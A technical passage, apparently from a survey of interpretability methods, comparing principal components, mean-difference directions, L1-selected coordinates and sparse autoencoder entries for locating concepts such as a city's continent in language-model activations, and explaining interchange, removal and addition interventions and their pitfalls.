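Im and Li describe the first component of the differences as the direction in which the differences vary most, and note that it is undefined if all the differences are equal. This is true only of centered PCA. Their plots for one behavior, accepting correction by humans, show the problem from the toy example, because the two groups of activations differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first component.

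The vectors' different lengths are a second reason for the gap. The principal components had length one and were multiplied by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. For refusal, the first component of the differences gave 64.5 percent when added and 63.0 percent when subtracted, so it hardly moved the model. This could be because the direction was wrong or because the vector was too small. The mean difference also lowered the probability of the intended answer more on questions where the model already preferred that answer. Adding it lowered this probability by 7 to 53 points across all seven behaviors, while adding the first component of the differences lowered it for five behaviors, by at most 19 points.

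Im and Li also prove that, of all fixed vectors v, the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. This follows from the fact that an average minimizes squared error. A vector that is optimal in this sense may not isolate the concept. In the city example, the optimal vector for turning European activations into Asian ones is (0, 2, 0.6), and it is optimal partly because it changes the language too.

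Uncentered PCA removes most of the gap. Henry compared it with the mean difference on 17 concepts in six models, using the same sentence pairs and layers for both methods and a design fixed in advance. Henry scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random sentence with the concept has a higher projection than a random sentence without it. The mean difference scored 0.0071 higher at one of the two layers tested for each concept and 0.0045 higher at the other. Its average score was higher in all six models, but the margin is too small to matter for most purposes.

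The average gap is small, but uncentered PCA does badly in a minority of cases. In 111 of the 204 combinations of model, concept and layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and the gap was only 0.003. In the 26 combinations where the similarity was below 0.90, the gap was 0.139. The formula for uncentered PCA predicts this pattern, since the component moves away from m when the pairs vary too much around their average. The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern, because weighting the group averages that Henry reports by group size gives an overall gap of about 0.028, several times the figure in the study. Either way, it makes sense to compute both directions and to distrust the component if they disagree.

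Nguyen and Leng's results fall between these two. Their method, SAND, scales every difference to length one before adding them up. The resulting direction is close to the ordinary mean difference and much less close to the PCA direction. They used the directions to choose the most truthful answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With six example questions, SAND averaged 62.3 percent over three Llama-2 chat models, and PCA averaged 60.7 percent. On four other question sets, with three base models each, SAND's average advantage over PCA ranged from 0.3 to 5.0 points.

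These tests measure different things. Henry and the question-answering part of Nguyen and Leng's study test reading a concept from activations, where a component that is slightly off can still separate the groups. Im and Li test changing the activations, where both length and direction matter. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, also found mixed results when they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with the first component of paired differences, among other directions. With this component, the models translated text into Mandarin Chinese, German and Spanish about as well as with the alternatives, but they produced no valid translations of Python programs into JavaScript. Success with one concept is therefore little evidence that PCA will work for another.

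### Too few examples

PCA needs more activations than dimensions to determine all its components. A hundred activations have at most 99 components with nonzero variance, because centering removes one dimension. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, a hundred activations would leave the other 2,205 directions undetermined.

This may explain why principal components did poorly on one task in the MIB benchmark. The task has about 100 training examples, all multiple-choice questions whose answer is stated in the prompt, such as what color a box is. To find coordinates that hold the model's answer, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select either principal components or neurons. They then swapped the selected coordinates between prompts and counted how often the model gave the answer that the swap should produce. For Gemma-2-2B, the average over layers was 57 percent with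 principal components and 84 percent with neurons. On school science questions, with far more examples, the averages were 78 and 82 percent.

Mueller and colleagues suspect that the small sample harmed the components, though they did not test this by varying its size. Swapping the entire activation scored 61 percent, more than swapping only the selected components. A mask over a complete set of components could have matched that score by selecting all of them, so the components may not have covered the whole space, which would fit their explanation. The mask may instead have overfitted its hundred examples. The averages overstate the failure, because at the best layer the components reached 96 percent and the neurons 99 percent.

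The first component alone can need much less data. In Henry's study, the gap between uncentered PCA and the mean difference stayed about the same from 10 pairs to 200, which suggests that the component's tilt toward the noise caused the gap, rather than a shortage of pairs. But the mean difference can also depend on which pairs are sampled. When Henry split 250 pairs into halves and computed the direction from each, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.97 in the other seven models. The same check works for a principal component if one ignores the sign of the cosine, and it takes almost no compute.

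### Why variance cannot identify a concept

More data fixes the sampling problems, but principal component analysis still can't separate independent concepts that have equal variance. Suppose that continent and language are independent and both have a variance of 1. Their covariance matrix then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The principal components could therefore be the two concept axes, or those axes rotated by 45 degrees, which mix continent and language.

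Almost equal variances cause nearly the same problem as equal ones. With variances of 1 and 0.95, a correlation of about 0.05, which easily arises by chance in a sample of 400 cities, rotates the components by 32 degrees. With the original variances of 1 and 0.25, the same correlation would rotate them by only 2 degrees. So PCA recovered the hidden axes in the uncorrelated version of the city example because their variances happened to be very different, and we have no reason to expect the variances of attributes in a language model to differ that much.

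*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a far more general result. Any set of independent factors with a joint density can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that each depend on all of the old ones but have the same joint distribution. Data produced from the old factors could equally well have come from the new ones, so no method can identify the right set from the data alone, however much data there is and whatever statistics the method uses. Separating the factors requires labels or some assumption about how the factors produce the data.

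Independent component analysis, a relative of PCA, makes the modest assumptions that the factors are independent and that the data are a linear mixture of them. If continent and language were independent, with two equally common values each, the four kinds of city would form the corners of a square. PCA could not find the square's axes because it uses only the covariance, which is the same for a square as for a round cloud. Independent component analysis can recover the axes from the corners, up to order and sign. It would not recover them for the cities in the example, because their continent and language are correlated.

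## Selecting the components that carry an attribute

Principal components come without labels, so Huang and colleagues use labeled data to find the ones that carry an attribute. They train a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to predict the attribute from an activation's coordinates on the components. The components that keep a nonzero weight become the feature for that attribute.

### The classifier and its penalty

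For an attribute with two values, the classifier makes its prediction from the sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where sⱼ is the score on component j and wⱼ is its weight. Training looks for the weights that minimize

average prediction error + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and α sets its strength. If an attribute has more than two values, each component needs one weight per value, so with six continents each component has six weights. A component joins the feature if any of its weights is above a small threshold. The comparison should use absolute values, since a large negative weight is as informative as a large positive one.

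Huang and colleagues used scikit-learn, a Python library in which the user sets a number C instead of α. It minimizes

C × (sum of the prediction errors) + |w₁| + |w₂| + …

Dividing this by C and by the number of examples n gives the first formula, with α = 1/(nC). A larger C therefore means a weaker penalty, although the RAVEL paper calls C the penalty's coefficient. With a C of 0.1, the classifier uses few components, and with a C of 1,000, the penalty barely restricts how many it uses. Adding examples without changing C also weakens the penalty.

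### How the penalty produces exact zeros

The effect is easiest to see with squared error. Let y be +1 for cities in Asia and −1 for cities in Europe, and divide each component's scores by their standard deviation. Scores on different principal components are uncorrelated, so when we average ½(y − w₁s₁ − w₂s₂ − …)² over the cities, no term combines two weights. Apart from a constant, each weight w contributes

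½w² − rw + α|w|

where r is the correlation between y and the scores on that component. We can therefore choose each weight separately.

Suppose that r is positive. As w rises from zero, this expression at first changes at the rate α − r. If α is larger than r, any positive weight increases the expression, so the best weight is exactly zero. If α is smaller than r, the minimum is at w = r − α. Negative correlations work the same way with the signs reversed. The penalty thus moves every correlation toward zero by α, stopping at zero. A penalty of ½αw² would instead give a weight of r/(1 + α), which is smaller than r but never zero.

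In the city example, the first component holds only the prompt format, so its correlation with continent is 0. The second component's score is 0.944c + 0.331l, and its average product with c is 0.944 + 0.331 × 0.3 = 1.043. Dividing this by the score's standard deviation, 1.051, gives a correlation of 0.992. The same calculation for the third component gives −0.126.

| Component | Correlation with continent | Weight with α = 0.2 | Weight with α = 0.1 |
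|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.992 | 0.792 | 0.892 |
| Third | −0.126 | 0 | −0.026 |

A penalty of 0.2 keeps only the second component, and a penalty of 0.1 keeps the second and third. The classifier correctly gives no weight to the prompt format, even though the format accounts for 87.8 percent of the variance.

Neither selection isolates continent. The second component is partly a language direction. The second and third together span the whole plane of continent and language, so a feature made of both contains everything about a city's language. Without a penalty, the classifier's weights would be 0.992 and −0.126, and the sum of the two standardized scores with those weights equals c exactly for every city. But Huang and colleagues use the weights only to decide which components to keep, and then include each of those components in full.

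### What the classifier selected in RAVEL

Huang and colleagues tried C values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 1,000. The selected set largely overlapped with the first k principal components, whatever its size. For most attributes, the largest set had the highest Disentangle score, which is the average of the Cause and Iso scores.

The overlap suggests that the labels had little influence on the choice, since anyone could pick the first k components without labels. It also means that the features for different attributes shared most of their components. In the city example, language correlates at 0.696 and 0.718 with the second and third components. A penalty of 0.2 therefore selects both components for language, so the two features share the second component.

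One possible cause is the scale of the scores. Huang and colleagues standardize the entries of the activations before PCA, but they do not describe rescaling the scores afterward. Without rescaling, a component is kept only if α is smaller than its correlation with the attribute times the standard deviation of its scores. A component with smaller scores needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and the penalty grows with the size of the weight. For language, the product is 0.732 for the second component and 0.273 for the third, so a penalty of 0.3 would drop the third component, although it is more closely correlated with language than the second.

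The classifier may also have memorized the cities, just as the probes tested on unseen templates could have. The first components probably separate cities well, which would help equally in predicting continent, language and longitude. A less troubling explanation is that the model stores these attributes along its directions of greatest variance. Comparing the selected sets with the first k components, and with random sets of the same size, would show how much the classifier improves the selection.

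The largest set usually scored best, which also suggests that the selection worked poorly. A small set that held only the target attribute should have beaten a large one because its Iso score would be higher. The largest sets contained about half of all the components. Selecting that many is close to replacing the whole activation, and the two scored about the same on unseen entities (39.5 and 40.5 percent).

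### Sparse autoencoders as another set of coordinates

The same classifier can select among the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions. The version that Huang and colleagues trained computes

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has 16,384 entries for an activation with 4,096, and each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one entry. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ to minimize the sum of

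‖h − ĥ‖ + |f₁| + |f₂| + …

over the training activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is again an L1 penalty, but it applies to the entries of f for every activation, whereas the classifier's penalty applies to one fixed set of weights. For each type of entity, Huang and colleagues trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set.

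Each entry is meant to represent one concept, since a text involves only a few of the many possible concepts. But the penalty can be lower when entries merge concepts. In the city example, with its continent and language axes, a dictionary could have four directions, one each for Asia, Europe, Japanese and French. Representing Tokyo, at (1, 0.5), then takes 1 unit of the Asia entry and 0.5 of the Japanese entry, for a penalty of 1.5. Another dictionary could have one direction for each combination, such as Asian and Japanese-speaking. Representing Tokyo then takes only one entry, with the value √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. Both dictionaries have four entries and rebuild every city perfectly, but the second has the lower loss, even though none of its entries represents a continent alone.

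Karvonen, Rager and colleagues describe a related problem called feature absorption in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs. When one concept implies another, as being in India implies being in Asia, activating an entry for each is redundant, so the loss is lower with an "India" entry and an "Asia except India" entry. If a researcher selected the second entry as the feature for Asia, it would work for Tokyo but fail for Mumbai. In the tests, absorption got worse as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns coarse and fine concepts together.

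Unlike a full set of principal components, an SAE also loses part of the activation. After changing some entries, one can add the original error h − ĥ back to the result so that nothing else changes. Karvonen and colleagues do this in several tests but not in their version of RAVEL, where adding the error back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, plausibly because the error still contains information about the original city.

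With SAE features, the best C varied by attribute, so the largest set did not consistently perform best as it had with principal components. The SAE features also scored higher on RAVEL overall.

Whether SAE entries predict concepts better than other coordinates depends on how many coordinates the classifier may use. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with PCA on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The SAEs' advantage grew substantially as the number of coordinates rose from one to five. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no advantage over classifiers that could use the whole activation. Using activations of Gemma-2-9B, they took the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose averages differed most between the classes and trained an L1 classifier on them. On each of 113 datasets, they used validation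 data to choose between this classifier and five ordinary ones, including a regression on the first principal components. The SAE classifier won on 14 datasets, and adding it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. It also did not help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

One advantage of SAE entries is that people can inspect the ones a classifier selects. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight entries with the largest differences included one that responds to objects and materials from scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant entry raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.024 on test prompts in another language, which suggests that some of the other seven reflected accidents of the training data.

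### Ranking coordinates one at a time

Scoring each coordinate separately and keeping the best k is simpler than training a penalized classifier. The two methods are equivalent when the coordinates are uncorrelated and standardized and the loss is squared error, because the L1 penalty then keeps exactly those coordinates whose correlation with the label exceeds α. For an attribute with two values, ranking standardized coordinates by the difference between the class averages gives the same order. The methods can disagree only when the coordinates are correlated, as neurons and SAE entries usually are, or when they have different scales.

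*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, found small differences between methods of selecting neurons. It covered over 100 properties of text, such as part of speech and programming language, in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, Gurnee and colleagues used several methods to select up to eight feed-forward neurons, then trained a new classifier on each selection. The table gives the average F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

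| Selection method | One neuron | Eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Largest weights under an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 classifier was the worst of the informed methods for choosing a single neuron and the best for choosing eight. Scoring neurons separately can select several that carry the same information, whereas a classifier gains little from a second copy. All the informed methods considered only neurons with a large difference between class averages, so none could find a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. Eight random neurons scored 0.755, which shows how widely predictive information is spread.

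These classifiers are also used to compare SAEs, on the assumption that a good dictionary lets a few entries predict a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how reliable these comparisons are. A version with 113 datasets and a cross-validated L1 penalty was the most reliable metric tested. When the classifier used one or five entries, its accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.002 across five random seeds on one SAE. But it barely separated four similar SAEs. With 16 entries, a different one of the four scored best with each of three training seeds.

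### Correlated coordinates make the choice unstable

When two SAE entries are near-duplicates, an L1 penalty can drop one of them even if both predict the label almost equally well. Suppose that the entries have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with the label. With a penalty of 0.1, the first entry gets a weight of 0.70. The second entry's correlation with what the first leaves unexplained is 0.79 − 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.097, which is below 0.1, so its weight is zero. In another sample of cities, the two correlations with the label might be 0.79 and 0.80, and the classifier would keep the second entry and drop the first. A researcher might wrongly conclude from either sample that only one entry carries the attribute.

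Ranking by correlation would keep both entries in both samples. Another remedy is to remove the selected entries and run the selection again, which Gurnee and colleagues recommend for finding all the important neurons. Repeating the selection on random halves of the cities would reveal the problem, because the selected sets would differ.

Principal components avoid this form of instability because their scores are uncorrelated in the data used for PCA. But components with nearly equal variances can rotate from one sample to the next, so "the second component" may not always refer to the same direction.

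SAE dictionaries often contain several similar entries for one broader concept, a pattern called feature splitting. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that such entries can have very different ranks. For tasks such as making a model's text more positive, they ranked entries by four statistics, including the difference between class averages. Most of the entries that resembled a trained classifier's direction ranked near the top, but some ranked low. They then made 32 new sets, each combining the top 50 entries with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets changed the output more successfully than the original top 100. This alone is weak evidence against the ranking, because the best of 32 sets would probably beat the original by luck even if the ranking were sound.

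Their second test is more convincing. They replaced some of the lower-ranked entries with close neighbors of the top ones, giving less weight to less similar neighbors. In Llama-2-7B, with entries ranked by the difference between averages, this raised the success rate from 59.7 to 62.7 percent for sentiment and from 80.8 to 85.3 percent for avoiding toxic text. In Gemma-2-2B, the same change added only 0.6 and 0.02 points.

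Retraining the SAE can also change the dictionary, because ordinary SAEs have no guarantee of a unique solution, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Their alternative trains on the differences between pairs of activations. They prove that it recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if the activations are linear in the concepts and the pairs vary enough. One condition is that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together include changes in every other concept. Pairs of cities come close to violating this, since two cities in the same country are almost always on the same continent.

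### Whether the model uses what the classifier finds

All these selectors assume that the model uses a coordinate to produce an attribute if the coordinate predicts it. The birth-year probe for Llama-2-7B showed that this assumption can fail for directions, and it can also fail for individual coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predict a person's gender, occupation and whether the person is alive, but setting such a neuron to zero had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. They suggest that the model might have computed the fact earlier, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons could take over. Some predictive neurons do affect the output. Setting a neuron for French text to zero in the smallest Pythia model raised its prediction loss on French by 8 percent, though zeroing a similar neuron in the largest model changed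 the loss by only 0.2 percent.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes the same distinction for SAE entries in Gemma-2 models. Converting an entry's direction directly into next-token scores shows which output words it favors. An entry has a high input score if it is active on text containing those words, and a high output score if strengthening it makes the model write them. Entries with high output scores were much more effective for changing the model's text, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. A classifier trained on activations only uses information about when entries are active, not about how they affect the model's output.

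Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the assumption on a task whose correct computation is known. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head, on sequences such as ([{}]), in which every bracket must close in the right order. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent open bracket. They trained probes for the depth of nesting and for the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and measured accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open.

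Removing the depth directions did not reduce the accuracy of the four models trained on harder versions of the task. The distance experiment compared the probe's directions with random ones in the main model with 64-entry activations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Number of directions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
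| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

Removing the distance directions had a small effect, and removing random directions did more damage at every size. The probe had therefore found a part of the activation that mattered unusually little to the output. By contrast, preventing the model from attending to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points in the harder versions, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

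The distance result is less surprising than it looks, because the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, compared with 0.67 for the depth probe. The type of bracket that has to close next is a stronger case. A probe predicted it from the activations with 100 percent accuracy, but removing that probe's directions still had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention connection.

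Even so, the model does seem to use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight probe directions from the vectors that determine where the model attends, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 78 percentage points. The results may differ because the probes read the output of the last layer. By then the model has already used attention to find the matching bracket, so removing the directions there would come too late to disrupt the search.

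Karvonen and colleagues note that, in a spelling task, SAE entries at a word's own token lose their effect in later layers, once attention has moved the information to the end of the prompt. The same can happen with the name of a city. At a late layer, a classifier could select components that predict the continent perfectly, even though changing them would no longer affect the answer. For their version of RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the classifier and used the results of interventions to learn which entries to select.

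## Changing an activation along the chosen directions

To test whether the model uses the chosen directions, a researcher changes an activation along them, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with the original. The researcher can swap in the value from another prompt, remove the value, or add a fixed vector.

### Three operations

Let the rows of a matrix W be k perpendicular unit vectors. Then Wh lists the projections of an activation h onto these vectors, and WᵀWh is the part of h in the subspace they span. Subtracting that part leaves (I − WᵀW)h, where I is the identity matrix.

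The interchange intervention takes the part inside the subspace from a source prompt and everything else from the base prompt:

h′ = (I − WᵀW)h_base + WᵀWh_source

Removal keeps only the part outside the subspace:

h′ = (I − WᵀW)h

Addition moves the activation along a direction u by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αu

For example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on u = (0.6, 0.8). If the source's projection is 5, the swap gives (3.8, 3.4). Removal gives (0.8, −0.6). Adding 3u gives the same result as the swap only because the two projections differ by 3. If the base activation had a projection of 4, the swap would add 1u to reach 5, while adding 3u would raise the projection to 7.

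The swap tests whether the subspace carries a value that the model uses, and removal tests whether the model depends on the subspace. Removal is also a stricter test of whether a set of coordinates is complete. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few coordinates can alter a model's behavior even when many others also represent the concept, whereas setting coordinates to zero removes the concept only if the set includes all of them. Removal results are harder to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, and one that answers wrongly may have suffered general damage. Zero may also be an unusual value for the projection. If cities have an average projection of 7, it makes more sense to set the projection to 7. The general formula is h′ = h − WᵀW(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average activation.

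Adding a direction to an activation tests whether it moves the output toward a concept. This needs no source prompt, so researchers can do it while a model writes free text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarizes earlier findings that the effect varies between prompts, sometimes moves the output away from the concept, and can degrade the text at high strengths. A successful test shows that the direction can influence the output, but the model may never use it that way on its own.

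### Swapping Paris and Tokyo step by step

With principal components of layer 16 in Llama-2-7B, the interchange intervention works as follows.

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and save the layer-16 activation for the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and save the layer-16 activation for "is", the last token of "Paris".
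3. Normalize both activations in the same way as for PCA, and compute their scores on the principal components.
4. Replace Paris's scores on the selected components with Tokyo's. Keep Paris's scores on all the others.
5. Convert the scores back to a normalized activation, multiply each entry by its standard deviation, and add the average.
6. Put the result in place of the original activation for "is" and continue the base run through the remaining layers. The tokens after "Paris" can now draw on the changed activation through attention.
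7. Read the most likely next token.

The researcher then repeats the swap under "People in Paris speak" to check that the language stays the same.

Undoing the normalization matters because the swap would otherwise have the wrong size in each entry. If D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the averages cancel, and steps 3 to 5 amount to

h′ = h_base + D WᵀW D⁻¹(h_source − h_base)

Suppose two entries of the activation have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) in normalized units, and Tokyo's activation minus Paris's is (10, 0.5). The normalized difference is (1, 1), and its projection onto the direction is 1.4. Converted back to the original units, the direction is (6, 0.4), so the correct swap adds 1.4 × (6, 0.4) = (8.4, 0.56) to Paris's activation. Without the conversion, the swap would add (0.84, 1.12), which is a tenth of the correct amount in the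 first entry and twice the correct amount in the second.

### The swap in the city example

In the example with three hidden axes, Paris has continent and language coordinates (c, l) = (−1, −0.5), and Tokyo has (1, 0.5). Suppose the model answers "Asia" if c is positive and "Japanese" if l is positive. Paris scores −1.109 on the second component, (0.944, 0.331), and Tokyo scores 1.109. Replacing Paris's score with Tokyo's adds 2.218 × (0.944, 0.331) = (2.09, 0.73) to Paris's coordinates.

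| What the swap replaces | Resulting (c, l) | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −0.5) | Europe | French |
| Second component | (1.09, 0.23) | Asia | Japanese |
| Third component | (−1.09, −0.23) | Europe | French |
| Second and third components | (1, 0.5) | Asia | Japanese |
| True continent axis | (1, −0.5) | Asia | French |

Only the last swap has the intended effect. The first principal component encodes the prompt format, so including it changes neither answer. No subset of the principal components isolates continent, no matter how well a classifier chooses among them.

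The mean difference between Asian and European cities also fails, but by less. Swapping along it gives (1.11, 0.13), so the language still flips. The answer stays "French" only if the direction tilts no more than about 13 degrees from the continent axis toward the language axis. The mean difference tilts by 17 degrees and the second component by 19.

A swap can even produce a value that neither city has. Suppose the source is an Asian city where people speak French, at (1, −0.5). Swapping the second component moves Paris to (0.78, 0.12), and the model answers "Japanese", although people speak French in both cities. The cities differ on both the second and third components. The second difference adds 0.62 to l and the third subtracts 0.62, so together they leave the language unchanged. Swapping only the second component adds the 0.62 without subtracting it.

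### Real values in combinations that never occur

Huang and colleagues take the new value from an actual run of the model because most possible interventions would set activations to values that no input produces. Mueller and colleagues prefer swapping in values from other runs to using noise or constants for the same reason. For example, if cities have projections between −2 and 2, setting a projection to 50 reveals little about how the model handles cities.

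Combining values from different natural activations can produce an activation that would not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If the radius is 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates exhaustively will eventually produce points outside nearly any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the swapped coordinates. They also tested interventions on trained models using mean differences, SAE reconstructions and trained subspaces. In each case, the changed activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed from each other.

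The same thing happens in the city example. Natural cities occur only at the four points (±1, ±0.5), but swapping the second component puts Paris at (1.09, 0.23). Swapping along the true continent axis gives a natural point, because the example includes Asian cities where people speak French. A real model has seen no Asian city that otherwise matches Paris, so even a perfect swap would create a new combination. We couldn't test whether attributes are separate if we avoided all such combinations.

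According to Grant and colleagues, a departure from natural activations does not undermine most claims if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, because the model then gives the expected answer through a mechanism it does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that replacing a base activation's projection onto a direction with a source activation's projection can change the output through a component that is the same in both activations. For example, take two perpendicular unit directions, a and b. The source and base activations differ by 2 along a, but changes along a have no effect on later layers. The activations do not differ along b, but a change along b would affect later layers. Their projections onto (a + b)/√2 differ by √2, so the swap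 adds a + b to the base activation, and the added b can change the output. Replacing the whole activation would add only 2a and have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this illusion is less likely in the residual stream than in the values inside feed-forward blocks. PCA does not select for directions that produce it, because PCA never uses the model's output. But a principal component can still have such an effect by accident, as shown by the swap that gave "Japanese" for two French-speaking cities.

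The distance from a changed activation to natural ones does not reliably identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the researchers switched them off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about gender pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation identified these interventions worse than chance, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.21 to 0.46. On the other task, subject–verb agreement, the area was at most 0.62.

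Liu and Chen's test of the later layers worked better. It restricted each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. The area fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons, so the problem may be uncommon there, but this test would miss many subtler cases.

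Simple checks on the changed activation can also be too lenient. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares changed activations in Gemma 3 with the originals and finds cosine similarities above 0.99 and lengths within about 10 percent. But most pairs of natural activations at the same positions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.997 to about 4 degrees, so a changed activation could have a similarity of 0.99 to the original and still be unusual. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would make the check more sensitive.

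### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher encodes both activations, copies the selected entries from Tokyo's list into Paris's, and decodes the result. If e = h_base − ĥ_base is the reconstruction error for Paris and f′ is its list of entries after the swap, the activation changes by

W₂(f′ − f_base) − e

The first term is the intended intervention. The second changes the activation even if the researcher swaps nothing.

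Suppose that the autoencoder reconstructs Paris, at (−1, −0.5), as (−0.9, 0.1). Swapping entries that affect only the continent adds 2 to c and gives (1.1, 0.1), so the model answers "Asia" and "Japanese". The reconstruction alone would have changed the language answer to "Japanese", but the result could be mistaken for evidence that the swapped entries also carry language. Adding the error, (−0.1, −0.6), back to the edited activation gives (1, −0.5) and the correct language.

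Mueller and colleagues add the base prompt's reconstruction error back in all their SAE interventions, but Karvonen and colleagues leave it out in their version of RAVEL. Omitting it may erase information about other attributes. One can measure this loss by decoding without swapping any entries and counting how many answers change.

A good average reconstruction does not rule it out. Karvonen and colleagues measure reconstruction by how well the model predicts ordinary text when the decoded activation replaces the original. The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as it does with the original activation, and 0 if it predicts as badly as it does with the activation set to zero. Losing a few facts about cities would hardly change this score.

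A larger dictionary may not remove the error either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests whether the error is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular concept vectors. If it were, a linear formula should predict its squared length from the activation. Such a formula predicts the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, but it does notably worse for one part of the error. That part therefore probably does not consist of concepts missing from the dictionary.

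### Layer, token, number of directions and strength

The layer chosen for the swap has to come after the model has gathered the information about the city and before attention has moved that information to later tokens. Huang and colleagues found that swapping a subspace trained to isolate a city's country changed the country fairly often from layer 8 onward. But the share of other attributes left unchanged by the swap rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

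The choice of token affects what we can conclude from a success. Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. At the last layer of the prompt's last token, replacing the whole activation is guaranteed to produce the source prompt's answer, because the model computes its next-token scores directly from that activation. A success there is therefore not evidence about how the model stores facts about cities. Replacing the activation at the last token of the city's name leaves the name's earlier tokens unchanged, so later tokens can still get information about Paris from them.

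Copying along more directions transfers more of the source's value, but also more of its other attributes. For trained subspaces, Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions out of 4,096 and chose among them using development data. Mueller and colleagues fixed the number at an eighth of the activation's dimensions for the city tasks.

A swap moves the projection exactly to the source's value, which gives it a natural strength. One can also move the projection by a fraction or a multiple of that distance, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. In the city example, moving Paris 60 percent of the way to Tokyo along the second component gives (0.26, −0.06), which counts as Asian and French-speaking. A weaker intervention can therefore change one attribute without the other when a full swap changes both, but here both coordinates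 end up close to the values where the answers flip.

### Controls

We can check whether the chosen directions matter by repeating the swap with a random subspace of the same size. Averaged over random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, WᵀW equals (k/n)I, so the average swap moves the activation k/n of the way from base to source. With 128 of 4,096 directions, that is about 3 percent, so a selected subspace that changes many answers clearly does better than chance. With 2,048 directions, a random swap moves the activation halfway on average, and we should expect it to change many answers too.

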